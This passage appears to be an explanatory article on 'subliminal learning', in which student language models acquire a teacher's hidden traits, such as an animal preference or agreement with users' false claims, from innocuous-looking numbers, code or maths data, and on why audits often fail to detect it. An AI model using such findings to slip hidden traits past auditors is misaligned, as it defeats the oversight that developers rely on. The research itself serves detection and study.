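A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects that difference, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The effect appears in a small image network. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student network then trains on images of random noise, learning to match extra teacher outputs that had no role in the teacher's training. If the student began with the teacher's starting weights, it recognises digits well above chance, although it never trained on one. In Madl's tests, a student with different starting weights did no better than chance.

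The theorem covers one small step and doesn't establish how large the movement will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, but the teacher in the cat experiment keeps its original weights and is given an extra instruction. Cloud's group also got the effect with fine-tuned teachers, which fit the theorem better.

### Rival explanations

Two explanations focus on particular tokens. A model represents far more tokens than it has dimensions, so a change that makes "owl" more likely can also make "087" more likely. Amir Zur and others proposed that such entangled tokens carry the trait. Simon Schrodi and others then found that the transfer doesn't require this entanglement. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the few places where the teacher's bias changes which token it would choose. Nief and colleagues report that leaving those tokens out of training eliminated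 the effect. These findings identify the tokens that matter but don't explain why learning a different digit should change a student's favourite animal.

In an explanation based on log-linearity, the trait adds a small term to the log-probability of each output. Each example is very weak evidence of the trait, but the evidence adds up. If an example favours "the teacher loves cats" by 0.001 nats on average, 10,000 independent examples favour it by 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to one. Madl cites work by Aden-Ali and others in which the selection of data transmits a hidden trait, as do Zhao and Zhong. If selection is enough, a dataset can carry a hidden trait even when a trustworthy author wrote every example.

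#### Steering vectors

The student may instead learn an internal change that resembles the teacher's. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by giving teachers a preference through either a system prompt or a steering vector added at one layer. Students of steered teachers learned something very similar to the vector, at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers showed no such match, even when their preference was just as strong. When the researchers let the student learn only a steering vector, it picked up the preference from a steered teacher's numbers but not from a prompted teacher's.

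A single vector at one layer may be too simple to reproduce a prompt's effect, because a prompt changes activations throughout the model. Zhao and Zhong recorded the change that a prompt caused at every layer and added a fraction of it to an untrained student. Across 12 settings, the resulting shifts in preference correlated with the shifts from training at 0.35 to 0.81. Measures based on entangled tokens did much worse, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44.

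Hadley and Gultepe also added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. This made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the transfer. The result suggests that the models share arbitrary connections between animals and numbers, although the researchers tried only one noise design and don't claim to have proved the cause.

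#### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues report that the transfer depends on how the student is trained. In Qwen, it rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. But their paper lists only one learning rate, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one than LoRA, so a poorly chosen learning rate might explain the disappearance.

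Experiments without LoRA, including the one with digits, have also found hidden transfer. Madl trained all the weights of his main language-model students, and they still acquired a teacher's preferred word after he had excluded it from their training targets. But in his version closest to the number experiment, the probability of a favourite digit rose only from 0.00015 to 0.017. It is therefore too strong to call subliminal learning as a whole an artefact of LoRA, though LoRA may account for much of the strength of the animal results.

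The choice of model doesn't determine whether traits transfer either. Both groups trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, but Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe raised some preferences to nearly 100%. Going by the published settings, Nief and colleagues trained their student models for about 450 updates, and Hadley and Gultepe trained theirs for 5,000. Hadley and Gultepe had also searched for effective settings.

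#### Experiments that could separate the explanations

| Experiment with one set of generated numbers | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate separately and matching how well the students predict new numbers | LoRA artefact | Only the LoRA students gain the trait |
| Leave out the divergence tokens, or as many random ones, in both kinds of training | Divergence tokens | Only leaving out the divergence tokens stops the transfer |
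| Let students learn only vectors, at one layer or at every layer | Steering vectors | Vectors alone reproduce the transfer from prompted teachers |
| Train students that have different starting weights | Log-linearity, if outputs favour a trait similarly across models | Students gain the trait without shared weights |

More than one explanation could be right, because they describe different parts of the process. Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, while a steering vector describes the change in the student. Madl found that for one-word preferences, steering and entanglement described the same thing. A single internal direction accounted for about 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose, and the tokens it promoted most were typically the preferred word's entangled neighbours.

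The LoRA results may also be compatible with learned directions. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the largest component of the learned corrections reproduced most of the effect. Each component adds one direction, like a steering vector, but by an amount that depends on the token the model is reading. In Qwen, applying the corrections only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference. A student could therefore learn a simple change that a fixed vector, added equally at every token, would not match.

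### Invisible to whom?

A reader who checks the teacher's answers sees correctly formatted numbers and has no reason to reject any of them. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud's group gave the data to model judges and also put many examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

In principle, a statistical test must be able to distinguish these numbers from ones the same teacher generates without the instruction about cats. If the two datasets came from the same distribution, students trained on them would have the same preferences on average. Training a student on each dataset and asking it about animals is a two-sample test, though it takes a lot of compute. The best possible test on the datasets is therefore at least as accurate as comparing the students.

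The difference may still be invisible in any one number. Suppose each dataset contains 30,000 numbers, and 1,000 different numbers are equally common without the trait. The trait makes half of them 10% more common and the other half 10% less. A number that appears 30 times in the control data would then appear 27 or 33 times on average, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about eight. But an auditor can combine the counts $a_i$ and $b_i$ from the two datasets:

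$$X = \sum_i \frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i}.$$

If nothing had changed, $X$ would be about 1,000, give or take 45. Here it would be about 1,150, which would rarely happen by chance. Numbers in the same answer aren't independent, so the auditor should set the threshold by shuffling whole answers between the datasets.

Counting how often each number appears could miss the signal. Hadley and Gultepe report that shuffling the numbers within each answer stops the trait from transferring but leaves these counts unchanged, so the test should also cover the order of the numbers and the prompt. A significant result wouldn't identify the trait, since any change to the teacher's instructions might change the numbers it generates. An outside auditor who receives only the finished dataset may have no control data.

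The student's activations before training haven't revealed the trait either. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 examples from a steered teacher and 512 control examples through the untrained model, and the difference in average activations had no detectable connection to the animal. The gradients, which show how training on the examples would change the model, did point partly towards the teacher's steering vector. This signal was clear in Gemma, weaker in Llama, and absent in data from prompted teachers. The researchers knew which vectors to look for, and they doubt they would have recognised the signal otherwise.

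Changes in a model's behaviour are easier to find after training. Hadley and Gultepe cite work by Julian Minder and others that exposed a model's new behaviour by comparing its activations before and after training. In their own tests, the change in a student trained by a steered teacher translated into words such as "cats", while the change in a student trained by a prompted teacher translated into words with no clear connection to the animal.

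Asking the trained student about its favourite animal is simpler, but the result depends heavily on context. Nief and colleagues found that 39.0% of their Qwen student's answers named cats when they used the system prompt from its training, but only 2.6% did with an empty system prompt. An auditor who left out the training prompt would probably have missed the preference.

### When an audit can work

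Madl's paper, from June 2026, asks which audits can detect a hidden transfer. He concludes that this depends on where in the network the trait travels. His check before training follows directly from the theorem. It computes the student's first update $g$ and measures how closely it points in the teacher's direction:

$$\text{coverage} = \cos(g, \Delta) = \frac{g^{\mathsf T}\Delta}{\|g\|\,\|\Delta\|}.$$

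Computing it requires the teacher's weights, which users of a closed model don't have.

| What the student acquired | Check before training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in a small image network | Predicted the transfer almost perfectly | Not needed |
| Preference for one word in a language model | Worked in one model and failed in another | Usually identified the word |
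| Agreement with users' false claims | Signal too weak to set a threshold | Detected an anomaly but found no word responsible |

For the image network, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's accuracy across 54 kinds of noise.

Madl increased a teacher language model's preference for a single word, such as "seven", and excluded that word from the student's training targets. The student's probability of using it still rose from about 0.00007 to between 0.5 and 0.6, because the student had learned from related words, such as "eight" and "nine", whose internal representations are similar. These words left clues in the data that a comparison of word counts might have found. But an auditor who deleted every mention of a brand, for example, could not assume that the preference for it was gone.

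This kind of transfer also worked between models with different starting weights, including a model from a separate pre-training run. Madl's explanation is that models trained on similar text learn similar relationships between words. Coverage depends on the starting weights, so it measures something that this transfer doesn't need. Coverage ranked a transferring case above a non-transferring one 94% of the time in a Pythia model but 49% in a Qwen model, which is no better than chance. An auditor who trusted coverage in Qwen would have approved many datasets that transmitted the preference.

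The preferred word was easier to find after training. Madl compared each student with others trained without the trait and looked for unusually probable tokens. In his main test, the right token was among the top five for all 32 students in each of two model families. In a larger test with weaker effects, it was among the top five 80% of the time.

This scan didn't explain a more complex behaviour, agreeing with false claims. Madl trained a teacher to do this and excluded words of agreement and correction from the student's targets, but a Gemma student still acquired 63% of the effect. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but editing the tokens it flagged left the behaviour unchanged. An ordinary test for agreement with false claims did reveal the behaviour, so only an auditor who didn't know to test for it would miss it. The training prompts still contained factual claims, so the data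 was related to the behaviour.

### How close this comes to ordinary training

Ordinary-looking data can carry these effects. Zhao and Zhong found transfer among related traits when the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems or Python code, as well as when it wrote numbers. But the teacher had a deliberately instilled preference, and the teacher and student began as the same model. Zhao and Zhong leave transfer between different models and in closed frontier models to future work.

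Madl came closer to a naturally occurring trait by using a public chat model, OLMo 2 1B. Its ordinary training had made words such as "always" and "often" more probable than in its base model, a harmless habit that was already documented. He removed one of these words from the data and trained a new student on the rest. The word became 1.7 times as probable as in the base model, an increase 6% to 28% as large as the chat model's.

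Reinforcement learning may also pass on traits that the text doesn't state. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a common method in which a student model writes eight answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that a judge scores highly. The student wrote only invented words or numbers, while the judge, a copy of the same model, preferred one of two animals. The student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's in 17 of 48 combinations of models, animals and methods, two of which the researchers had excluded as invalid.

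These shifts were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between students with opposing judges, and the animals that students named hardly changed. The score was the probability the judge assigned to the student's text. Developers often ask a judge to rate quality instead, which might transfer more or less of the judge's preference. Kim and Choi also report that a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers could transfer to the student. They detected no transfer of the animal preferences when the judge came from a different model family.

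None of these studies documents a commercial model that acquired a trait this way by accident. But the necessary conditions do occur, for example when a developer trains a new version of a model on an earlier version's answers and both start from the same base model. How often and how strongly traits transfer in those cases is unknown.
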